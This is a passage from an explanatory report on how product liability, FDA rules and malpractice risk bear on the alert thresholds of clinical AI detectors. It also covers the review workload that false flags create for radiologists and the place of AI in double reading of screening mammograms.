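The evidence in court might include a table of the thresholds the developer tested, with the number of missed cases at each. A developer that expects a judge to see this table may choose a lower threshold, or it may keep the threshold and write down its reasons more carefully.

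Under the directive, doctors and hospitals get no compensation for time spent on false flags. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to certain property or data. Its preamble excludes purely economic losses. A patient who has an unnecessary operation after a false flag could perhaps claim, but a hospital whose radiologists spend 55 extra hours on harmless marks cannot. This difference is better support than anything in American law for the claim that liability favours low thresholds.

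Even under these rules, a patient could argue that a tool was defective because its low threshold buried a true flag among hundreds of false ones. Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to mistakes that users make because they lose concentration. The rules are too new for courts to have tested this argument, or to explain the thresholds of the products in the studies above.

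### What the FDA asks for

Product liability applies after someone is hurt, but a developer must usually satisfy a regulator before selling a product. In the United States, the developer must first establish whether its software is a medical device. A 2016 law exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance, dated 6 January 2026, replaced a 2022 version, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

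To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as a discharge summary or clinical guideline. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

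Image detectors remain devices because they fail the first condition. Sepsis alarms also remain devices, partly because the FDA thinks a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. Drug interaction warnings and some summaries of patient records can qualify for the exemption.

The fourth condition gives developers a reason to leave the final check to a clinician. It does not require a low threshold, but it can make each flag take longer to review, since the clinician needs to see the reasons as well as the recommendation. The FDA seems aware of this problem and advises developers to avoid information overload and put the details that matter most for the decision first. This advice is not binding, and it concerns how software presents its reasons, so developers could follow it and still build a tool that raises far too many flags.

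The FDA (2020) has a separate device class for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. The regulation, which FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces, requires evidence of diagnostic accuracy with confidence intervals but sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Developers propose performance goals in their filings. According to summaries by the consultancy Innolitics, three Aidoc filings set a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and one of them added an AUC above 0.95.

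| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, BriefCase-Triage (2025 filing) | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Aidoc, free gas in the abdomen | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Aidoc, another triage filing | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Annalise, collapsed lung | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Annalise, collapsed lung under pressure | 94.3% | 95.8% |

A specificity goal of 80% rules out the most extreme thresholds. In the 10,000-case example, the setting with 95% sensitivity would just pass, with a specificity of 80.4%, but the setting with 99% sensitivity would fail, with a specificity of 57%. Software can still meet the goal and produce many false flags. Innolitics shows that Aidoc's 2025 filing gave a PPV of only 22.2%, with no goal for that measure. At that PPV, which implies a prevalence of about 2.6%, nearly four in five flags would be false, even though the software comfortably passed both accuracy goals.

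The device class also determines what happens to scans the software doesn't flag. Triage software leaves every scan in the reading queue, with ordinary care as the default, so it can speed up urgent cases but cannot reduce the number of scans to read.

### Liability in an economic model of design

Legal pressure on doctors could also change what developers build, even if nobody sues the developers. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) study this with a mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, starting from a 2024 US rule that forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms.

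In the model, a firm chooses how accurate its tool will be for two groups of patients, one of them disadvantaged. Accuracy costs more to achieve for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data. The firm earns a fee each time a doctor uses the tool. The doctor chooses between two treatments and consults the tool only when its information seems worth the cost and the legal risk. Liability arises only if the doctor follows wrong advice for a disadvantaged patient and the tool is less accurate for that group.

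While liability is low, the firm sells a tool with unequal accuracy. Its accuracy for the disadvantaged group is

ρ_y = ½ + βf(b + θℓ) ÷ (bκ_y)

Here β is the size of the disadvantaged group relative to the other, f is the fee, b is the benefit of the right treatment, and κ_y measures how expensive it is to make the tool accurate for the disadvantaged group. ℓ is the doctor's expected liability, and θ is the weight the doctor gives to money and legal risk. Since ℓ is in the numerator, more liability leads the firm to build a more accurate tool for these patients. Above a certain level of liability, the firm switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups.

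Suppose the groups are the same size, the fee is 0.3, and the cost coefficients are 1 for the advantaged group and 1.5 for the disadvantaged group. Without liability, the firm chooses an accuracy of 80% for the advantaged group and 70% for the disadvantaged group. If using the tool costs little and liability is high enough, the firm switches to 74% for both. Luan and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, as liability rises, doctors first use the tool less for disadvantaged patients, then more once the firm has improved it.

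The model shows how a rule aimed at doctors can affect a developer through lost sales. But it is little help in understanding alert thresholds. Within each group, the tool is equally likely to give a correct signal whichever treatment is right, so the firm cannot reduce misses by accepting more false flags, or the reverse. Luan and colleagues also deliberately leave out malpractice. A version with malpractice and a separate threshold might show that doctors want fewer misses, or that they want fewer flags to answer for.

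### Whether fear of lawsuits has changed any threshold

Fear of lawsuits could plausibly lead developers to lower a clinical AI tool's threshold, but there is little direct evidence so far that it has. The filing summaries report performance at the chosen threshold without explaining the choice, and developers do not seem to have publicly described making such a decision.

The filings also provide some evidence against it. In all five rows of the table, sensitivity and specificity are within two percentage points of each other, and Innolitics describes Annalise's setting as a "balanced operating point". If the scores in Aidoc's 2025 filing follow two equal bell curves, the company could have raised sensitivity to about 96 or 97% and still met its specificity goal, but it chose not to, at least at the default setting. Products already in hospitals don't all appear to be set to minimize misses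 either. At their makers' default thresholds, two of the three detectors in the Stockholm comparison missed more than a third of the bleeds.

Triage may be a lenient test, because a radiologist still reads the scans that the software misses, in the normal queue. A miss therefore delays the diagnosis but doesn't necessarily prevent it. A miss is more dangerous when software decides which images no human will read. This could explain why the first-pass eye-scan software had a target of 99% sensitivity. Its developers would have had good reason to choose that target even if nobody could sue them.

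Medical ethics would lead developers to the same preference even if they weren't worried about lawsuits. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, for example, justified their heavy penalty for missed cancers by the danger to patients.

Marketing and benchmark habits may matter as well. A company can advertise "99% sensitivity" in every country, whereas PPV changes with the prevalence at each hospital. Test sets also tend to make the review load look small because they contain so many sick patients. Innolitics reports that Aidoc tested its detector of free abdominal gas on 394 scans, and the reported percentages fit a split of 172 with free gas and 222 without. On that split, the tool would have raised 162 true flags and 12 false ones. If only 2% of scans showed free gas, the same tool would raise about 188 true flags and 530 false ones in 10,000 scans. A team that looks mainly at its test results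 could easily think that false flags are rare.

Customers, however, push developers to reduce false flags. The American hospital that tried a detector of blocked brain arteries withdrew it because radiologists thought it inaccurate, even though it had missed nothing. A developer that loses a contract this way loses money over false flags, and may lose it sooner than it would over a miss that takes years to reach court. This pressure is probably weaker when the software's buyers do not check its flags themselves, or when replacing it would mean replacing a whole record system.

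The new European rules may help separate these explanations. If developers lowered their products' default thresholds in Europe after December 2026 but not in the United States, liability would be a likely cause, because ethics, marketing and benchmark habits would give them no obvious reason to treat the two markets differently.

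## Why doctors check flags they doubt, and what each check costs

Suppose a radiologist is reading the head CT of an elderly patient who has fallen. The radiologist sees no bleeding, but the software has marked a bright line between the two halves of the brain. The line is probably calcium in the falx, which some detectors mistake for a bleed. The radiologist would like to ignore the mark and sign the report, but has several things to do first.

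The radiologist has to notice the flag, open the software's output and go back through the slices around the mark. If the mark does look like calcium, the radiologist still has to decide whether to mention it in the report. At the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) on 1 December 2026, the radiologist John Mongan pointed out that a radiologist may have to open a second system to see the result, and then enter it into the report by hand (Hagland, 2026, *At RSNA, radiologists ask where AI actually saves time*).

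If doubt remains, the radiologist may ask a colleague or recommend another scan. Reporting the mistake to the AI's maker takes more effort. In AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from the European Congress of Radiology, a speaker named Harvey says busy radiologists probably won't search documentation for an email address to report a single case.

All these steps take time, but the legal risk comes mainly from dismissing the flag. If the patient does have a bleed, the flag is evidence that the radiologist was warned about that spot. Checking takes perhaps a minute, and a wrong dismissal could lead to a lawsuit, so a radiologist may well check a mark that is almost certainly calcium.

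### The standard of care and the record of a flag

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. States define the standard differently, but it is roughly the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give with the resources available. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so missing one is not malpractice in itself. The jury has to decide whether a competent radiologist could have missed the bleed in question. If the AI flagged that bleed, the radiologist's case is harder to make, because the flag suggests that the bleed was visible enough to find.

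Radiologists have particular reason to worry about such cases. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of the claims against radiologists, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025 was about $344,000. These figures describe only claims that were made, so they don't show how likely a radiologist is to face one.

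Courts have set few precedents for claims about AI flags. Guha and Mello, two Stanford researchers, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of which had nothing to do with healthcare. But lawyers already argue about what doctors did with a computer's findings. Ryan Shuirman, a lawyer in North Carolina, told Kusterbeck that he had recently seen many malpractice claims centred on computer readings of scans or ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

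A flag can create paperwork even when it is irrelevant to the patient's immediate problem. In Shuirman's typical example, a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the computer reports a bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The block may have nothing to do with the pain, but Shuirman says it could still need follow-up later, and clear documentation so that the next doctors know about it.

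Deleting the software's marks would not remove the risk. An AuntMinnie article from years ago discussed this question for older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In it, Gerald Kolb, who has a law degree, said that the marks become part of the medical record once a radiologist uses them to interpret the images. Another expert thought a mistake was easier to defend than a missing record, and warned that saving only some marks would look bad in court.

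### How mock jurors judged a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag

Real verdicts are too rare to show how much a dismissed flag hurts a doctor's defence, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, they recruited more than 1,300 laypeople. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 people read about one who missed a lung cancer. In both stories, the patient was seriously harmed and the radiologist was being sued.

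The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the patient's side. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each version.

| Version of the story | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
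|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but a correct AI flag raised the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share fell by 6 points in the bleed case and 2 in the cancer case, though neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Radiologists therefore seem to take on extra legal risk when they override a flag, without getting reliable protection when the software leaves a scan unflagged.

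Bernstein suggested to Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors' responses to learning the tool's error rates fit this explanation. In the bleed case, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the tool's flags were false. The lower share was not significantly different from the result without AI. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each version. The researchers thought participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

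Some real detectors, including the Danish hospital's, raise a larger share of false flags than the half in this experiment. If jurors forgive a radiologist for doubting a tool whose flags are wrong half the time, they might be more forgiving when four out of five are wrong. In that case, a very low threshold would make each flag legally safer to dismiss, provided the jury heard the figure and took it seriously. The experiment did not test this, and a radiologist deciding whether to check a flag can't be sure what a jury would hear.

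### Reading the scan before and after seeing the flag

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work affects how jurors judge a miss. Their study of 282 participants appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. It used the same kind of bleed case, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the CT as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. A doctor then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleed and led to irreversible brain damage.

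In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

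These shares are close to those in the earlier bleed experiment, where 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the bleed and 56.3% did when there was no AI. Reading twice may remove most of the penalty for overriding a correct flag, though the comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants. Even so, more than half of the jurors thought the radiologist who read twice had failed in the duty of care.

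The double-reading radiologist had looked at the scan twice and had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The study changed both at once, so it isn't clear what the jurors were rewarding. If the independent opinion matters most, the second look could be brief, but a quick glance at the mark might not impress jurors who mainly want to see more effort.

Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice will take longer but reduce liability when a radiologist misses something, and that each practice has to weigh the two for itself. A hospital can't easily limit double reading to flagged scans, because a radiologist who knows a scan is flagged can no longer read it independently. Radiologists therefore have to read every scan once before seeing the AI's result. Those who already do so would only add the time for a second look. But a department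 that bought the software so that radiologists could start from its marks would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

The second look may help patients as well as protect doctors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that a first reading without AI should make radiologists less likely to fixate on the software's answer and more likely to get the diagnosis right. However, the experiment measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' accuracy.

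### How far the jury experiments apply to real cases

Participants in these experiments read a short account of a case and decided alone. In a real trial, expert witnesses explain what competent radiologists do, lawyers challenge them, and jurors discuss the case. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often radiologists would lose. The differences between versions are more informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random, although expert testimony could reduce those differences too.

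Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases never reach a jury. Jurors' attitudes can still matter, because both sides consider their chances at trial when they negotiate a settlement. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, said hospitals could use such results to decide whether to settle, which AI product to buy, and what workflow to require.

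Perhaps the biggest omission from the experiments is the patient with a false flag. In both experiments, the AI's flag was always right and the radiologist was always wrong. In practice, a radiologist who agrees with every flag will sometimes report a bleed that isn't there. This could be serious for a stroke patient, because doctors would withhold a clot-dissolving drug that might have prevented disability. That patient could sue too. A radiologist who thought only about the case in the experiments would underestimate the risk of agreeing with the software.

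### The argument that overriding AI is not in itself negligent

Some legal scholars are more lenient than the mock jurors were. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor in England is not negligent merely for declining to follow an AI system, even one more accurate than the average doctor. English courts apply the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

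Berz mainly argues that software's average accuracy is weak evidence about a particular decision. Software that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform the one who read the scan. It may also do worse for patients who are poorly represented in its training data. To show that the radiologist should have deferred to the software, the patient would need evidence that it was more reliable than that radiologist for that patient, which is rarely available.

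Berz thinks a duty to follow AI could arise, but only if its use were lawful and suitable for the patient, and an authority such as NICE, which publishes guidance for the health service in England, endorsed it. The doctor would also have to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave its result. Even then, a doctor who departed from the recommendation would not automatically be negligent, but would need to give a reasoned clinical explanation.

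Even with this argument, doctors still have reason to check flags. Berz expects a reasonable doctor at least to engage with a confident recommendation from a validated system, and wants doctors to document why they accepted or rejected it. A radiologist who looks at a mark, decides that it is calcium and writes down why would have a good defence, and a stronger one than a radiologist who ignored the mark, even if the tool was usually wrong. Berz adds that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to keep or disclose information it controlled, which is another reason not to delete the flag.

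The Bolam test may also fit disputes over treatment better than missed findings. It works well when doctors disagree about the right treatment and each option has respectable supporters. Many American states have a similar rule that protects doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession. But no school of medical opinion supports overlooking a visible bleed. The dispute would then be about whether the radiologist looked carefully enough, and a documented check of the flag would be useful evidence.

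### Radiologists who override a tool they don't trust

Doctors act on what they believe the law requires, whether or not they are right. In June 2026, Del Gaizo and colleagues published a survey of 65 American teleradiologists who were using version 1.0 of CINA, an FDA-cleared bleed detector from Avicenna.ai. Only 2 agreed that they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, but 21 (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. So at least 19 felt legally vulnerable overriding software that they did not say they trusted in a disagreement.

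This is fairly direct evidence that fear of blame can lead doctors to take doubtful flags seriously, though two thirds of the radiologists did not agree that they felt vulnerable. The survey was small, covered a single network, and relied on radiologists' own accounts of their work. It did not measure whether those who felt vulnerable spent longer checking flags.

Only seven of the 65 radiologists (10.8%) said that the software had reduced their reading time. Twenty-two (33.8%) thought that the time spent on false positives outweighed the benefits, including 12 of the 23 with specialist training in brain imaging but only 10 of the other 42. Specialists may have less to gain from a second opinion, although the groups are too small to be sure. However, 23 of the 65 thought that the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, so some of the extra checking may have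 been worthwhile for them.

Twenty radiologists said that frequent false flags made them second-guess their decisions. A few also mentioned consultations, and one wrote, "I frequently get consults." Measuring only the first doctor's reading time leaves out the review work that a consultation adds for a second doctor.

In seven comments, radiologists complained that the software's result was delayed or missing when they were ready to dictate the report. Five comments raised legal concerns, including what would happen if a result appeared after the radiologist had signed. One radiologist wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me." A late flag may force a radiologist to reopen a finished report and remember a patient from several scans ago, which probably takes longer than checking a mark during the first reading. It could also leave a record that wrongly suggests the radiologist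 ignored it.

### When departing from a recommendation is costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a mathematical model of why a doctor might act on a doubtful flag. In the model, a recommendation gives the doctor information about the patient and also makes some mistakes more painful. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor orders a test the algorithm recommends for fear of rejecting its advice and then missing a serious diagnosis.

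Without a recommendation, the model gives the same cost rule as the one for setting a threshold, with C_FP now standing for the cost of an unnecessary test and C_FN for the cost of a missed disease. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, Δ, which the doctor suffers only after dismissing a recommendation to test and turning out to be wrong. The penalty could be an audit, a lawsuit or simply regret. After a flag, the doctor orders the test when

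p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN + Δ)

Suppose a missed disease is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test. The doctor should then order the test when the probability of disease is above 2%. If the doctor also faces a penalty for missing the disease, and that penalty is as bad as another 50 unnecessary tests, the threshold falls to 1%. A patient with a 1.5% chance of disease now gets a test that the doctor would otherwise have considered unjustified.

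The model helps to define defensive medicine, the tests or checks that doctors do mainly to reduce their risk of being sued. If one in five flags marks a real bleed, looking carefully at each flag is good medicine. The extra work is defensive when a patient's probability of disease, after the doctor has considered the flag and everything else, falls between the two thresholds. McLaughlin and Spiess regard this defensive work as a loss because the doctor sets aside knowledge that the algorithm does not have.

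The jury experiment gives a rough idea of how large the penalty might be. A correct flag raised the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff from 56.3% to 72.9%, a relative increase of about 30%. If legal liability were the only harm from a miss, and a flag did not make a lawsuit more likely, the 2% threshold would fall only to about 1.6%. The real effect could be larger if a recorded flag encourages patients to sue or if doctors overestimate their legal risk, and smaller if doctors care mostly about the patient's health.

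McLaughlin and Spiess also show that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm should recommend the cautious action less often when doctors are reluctant to go against that advice. The doctors' own caution already leads to some unnecessary tests, so the algorithm should add fewer. A developer who lowers the threshold for fear of being blamed for a miss does the opposite, adding to the unnecessary tests that doctors' caution already causes.

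### When the doctor can choose whether to consult AI

*Artificial Intelligence on Call*, by Dai and Singh, models a doctor who decides whether to use AI. The patient needs either a standard treatment or a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. The doctor has some idea of which is right, and the AI gives a second opinion that is usually correct. The doctor cares about the patient, income and legal risk, and earns a fee for using the AI.

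Dai and Singh compare two ways of assigning liability. Under what they call the prevailing scheme, a doctor who gives the standard treatment is not liable, whatever the AI recommended. A doctor who gives a nonstandard treatment may be liable if the patient is harmed, with less risk if the AI recommended it and more if it did not. Under an emerging scheme, the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care, so a doctor may be liable only for departing from it.

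Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the doctor is already 98% sure that a patient needs the standard treatment. The AI will recommend the nonstandard treatment for about 7% of such patients. By Bayes' rule, the standard treatment is still right for 72% of those patients, because the doctor was so confident to begin with. Under the prevailing scheme, the doctor can ignore the AI and give the standard treatment without legal risk. Under the emerging scheme, a doctor who did so would be liable in the 28% of these cases where the standard treatment was wrong, but a doctor who followed the AI would not be liable in the 72% where the AI was wrong.

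Dai and Singh find that, under both schemes, doctors have a reason to use AI when they are already fairly sure of the answer, because they earn the fee and the AI is unlikely to contradict them. They may avoid it in more uncertain cases, where it could help most, because a contradiction is more likely and could be used against them. Greater accuracy can even make some doctors less willing to use the AI, because ignoring its advice becomes riskier. Neither scheme is better for every patient.

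The model concerns treatment choices, so it applies only loosely to image flags. Radiologists have no equivalent of the standard treatment that is always legally safe, because reporting a scan as clear can be the mistake. Those who feel vulnerable when they override a flag are behaving somewhat as if the emerging scheme were already in force. They also often can't avoid the AI. If the hospital runs the software on every head CT, it will create a record whether or not the radiologist wants one, and the radiologist can only choose how much time to spend on each flag.

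### Whether flags lead to extra tests

Checking a flag takes the radiologist's time, and if the check leads to another scan, it also affects the patient. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. In Baird's view, patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests, and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

This is plausible, and McLaughlin and Spiess's model shows how it could happen, but Baird was giving an opinion, not reporting a measurement. The jury experiments recorded verdicts and the teleradiology survey recorded attitudes, so neither can show how many extra tests doctors ordered. The survey's comments about consultations suggest that some checks spread beyond the first radiologist, but only three comments mentioned consultations or second-guessing.

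A hospital could measure how the software's flags affect follow-up testing by hiding them on a random half of its scans and counting the follow-up tests in each half. More testing with the flags visible would not by itself be evidence of defensive medicine, because some of the extra tests would be useful ones on patients whose disease the radiologist would otherwise have missed. The hospital would also need to know what the tests found.

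### Comparing the time saved with the time added

Reading time is easier to measure. Before the survey, the same network had studied how the bleed detector affected its radiologists' work. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) compared scans from August 2021 to May 2022, before the software arrived, with 61,704 scans from January 2023 to February 2024. The median delay of 1 minute 14 seconds per false flag in the examples above comes from this study. The software returned an error instead of a result on 3,383 of the later scans, or about 5%.

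That delay may overstate the time a flag adds. The false flags had causes such as calcium, changes after surgery, dead tissue from a stroke, and streaks or other image faults. Scans with these features may take longer to read even without software, so the scans themselves probably account for part of the delay. But reading time excludes any later consultation or test.

Mongan's talk at RSNA gives a simple way to use such figures. Mongan said that when a person supervises the software, automating one task creates another, so efficiency rises only if the time saved exceeds the time added. Mongan observed that hospitals often assume instead that any AI product will make them more efficient. Hagland also quotes Leonardo Bittencourt, a radiologist in Cleveland whose hospital tested several products early. Bittencourt warned that a radiologist may repeat a step throughout a shift even if it looks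 like one extra click to the team installing the product.

Time saved for patients should be counted separately from time saved for doctors. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a 2021 study of Aidoc's bleed detector, found that moving flagged scans up the queue was associated with a shorter wait before outpatients' and inpatients' scans were viewed. The reduction for emergency patients was not statistically significant. A shorter wait could help a patient with a bleed even if it doesn't shorten the radiologist's working day. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for shorter waits, but it should be aware of the tradeoff.

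The figures in Aidoc's 2025 filing show how much time a detector would have to save to pass Mongan's test. In 1,000 head CTs, about 26 of them with a bleed, it would raise roughly 24 true flags and 84 false ones. At 1 minute 14 seconds each, the false flags would take about an hour and three quarters. To recover that time, radiologists would have to read each of the 892 unflagged scans about 7 seconds faster. But a radiologist who is responsible for every scan, and who gains no clear legal protection when the AI also misses a bleed, has little reason to read the unflagged ones even that much faster.

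## When AI adds to the work of reading mammograms and when it reduces it

Breast screening offers a way to save radiologists' time that head CT does not. In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and software could replace one of them, at least for some women.

Screening programmes use two readers because a pair finds more small cancers than one reader, as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) explains. The two work independently. If they disagree, the mammogram goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some programmes also use arbitration when both readers are suspicious. If the suspicion remains, the service calls the woman back for more tests, such as ultrasound or further X-ray views, and sometimes a biopsy.

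These steps take very different amounts of time. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report that for every 1,000 women screened in Norway's national programme in 2024, radiologists made 2,000 first reads (the independent readings before any arbitration), discussed 72 mammograms in arbitration and called back 32 women, of whom about 6 had cancer. The researchers allowed one minute for each first read (about 33 hours in total), five minutes for each discussion between an average of 2.5 radiologists (15 hours) and an hour for each call-back (32 hours). These allowances are deliberately generous, since the average first read took 41 seconds and the average discussion just over two minutes. Still, a tool that saves time on first reads can easily lose it again if it leads to more discussions or call-backs.

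### Older software in American mammography

In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so software had no second reader to replace. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist checked each one. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Its use spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and the technology was costing over $400 million a year.

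The early results were poor. At seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the call-back rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so most of the extra work did not help them find more cancers.

Radiologists were new to the software in those years, and many still read mammograms on film. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software in a later period, 2003 to 2009, with 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without, so the earlier rise in call-backs did not recur. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the software's marks, but that still takes work. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, which they call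 the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

British researchers compared one radiologist using the same kind of software with two radiologists, to see whether the software could replace the second reading. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, an economic analysis found that the extra costs, including equipment, training and more assessments of women called back, outweighed the savings on reading.

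Newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, and they can give the whole examination a single score. They also seem to be better at finding cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it, and the call-back rate did not change significantly. The score matters more for workload than the better detection does, because a service can use it to decide how many people read each mammogram.

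### The places AI can take in double reading

AI can act as an extra reader, checking mammograms in addition to both radiologists. It can also replace one of the two radiologists who do the first reads, in which case a human settles any disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist. It can show marks to radiologists while they read, leaving the decision to them. Or it can score the mammograms beforehand, and each score determines whether two radiologists, one or none will read that mammogram.

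*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. On average, AI changed neither the number of cancers found nor the number of call-backs. But its effect on call-backs varied enormously between studies, partly because AI was used in different roles. The table shows some of the figures the paper collected, as changes from each programme's usual reading. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, tested AI both as an extra reader and as a replacement, on the same 55,581 women.

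| Role of the AI | First reads | Arbitration | Call-backs | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | 0% | +38% | +6% | +8% |
| Replaces one reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | −50% | −21% | −4% | +4% |
| Replaces one reader (Australian simulation) | −50% | +305% | −7% | −9% |
| Shows marks to both readers (Spain) | 0% | 0% | +13% | +54% |
| Sorts into one or two readers (MASAI trial, Sweden, interim) | −44% | about 0% | +5% | +20% |
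| Clears low scores, two readers for the rest (Swedish simulation) | −49% | −28% | −22% | −5% |

The Spanish study compared women screened before and after the AI was introduced, so its large rise in detection may have other causes as well. It does show that the AI's marks alone do not reduce the number of reads. The last row is the only one where some mammograms had no human reader.

### An extra reader in Aberdeen

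In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) tested a commercial AI system called Mia as an extra reader in a working screening service. They ran it on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with a third to arbitrate, and none of them saw the AI's output. If these readers cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again at the places it had marked.

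The AI sent 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, to the panel. The panel called back 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that ordinary reading had found. Four of those 11 women's mammograms had already gone through arbitration, so three people had cleared them. The panel reviewed about 122 mammograms for each extra cancer it found.

The study reports an 11.3% relative increase in call-backs. The share of women called back rose by half a percentage point, from about 4.5% to 5.0%. The reported 6% rise in workload counts each panel review as the work of one person. If each reader on the panel is counted, human reads rose by about 12% with two readers or 18% with three.

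About 90% of the reviews took less than a minute, though. Every review still came on top of the ordinary reads, so the results don't support de Vries and colleagues' conclusion that using AI in this way does not increase overall reading time. If each review took the midpoint of its recorded time band, the total was about 12 hours, or 24 to 35 hours of staff time for a panel of two or three. At the Norwegian allowance of an hour each, the 55 call-backs would have taken another 55 hours. Together, the reviews and call-backs come to seven or eight hours of work for each extra cancer found, which many services would probably consider worthwhile.

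A higher threshold would have cut the panel's work. In a simulation with a more specific setting, the AI sent 896 mammograms to the panel, leading to 45 call-backs and the detection of 10 cancers. The more sensitive setting added 449 reviews and 10 call-backs to find one more cancer. The AI could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. A tool that could might have reduced the work too, because in more than half of the dismissed cases the panel made that comparison and saw no notable change.

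### Replacing one reader can move the work to arbitration

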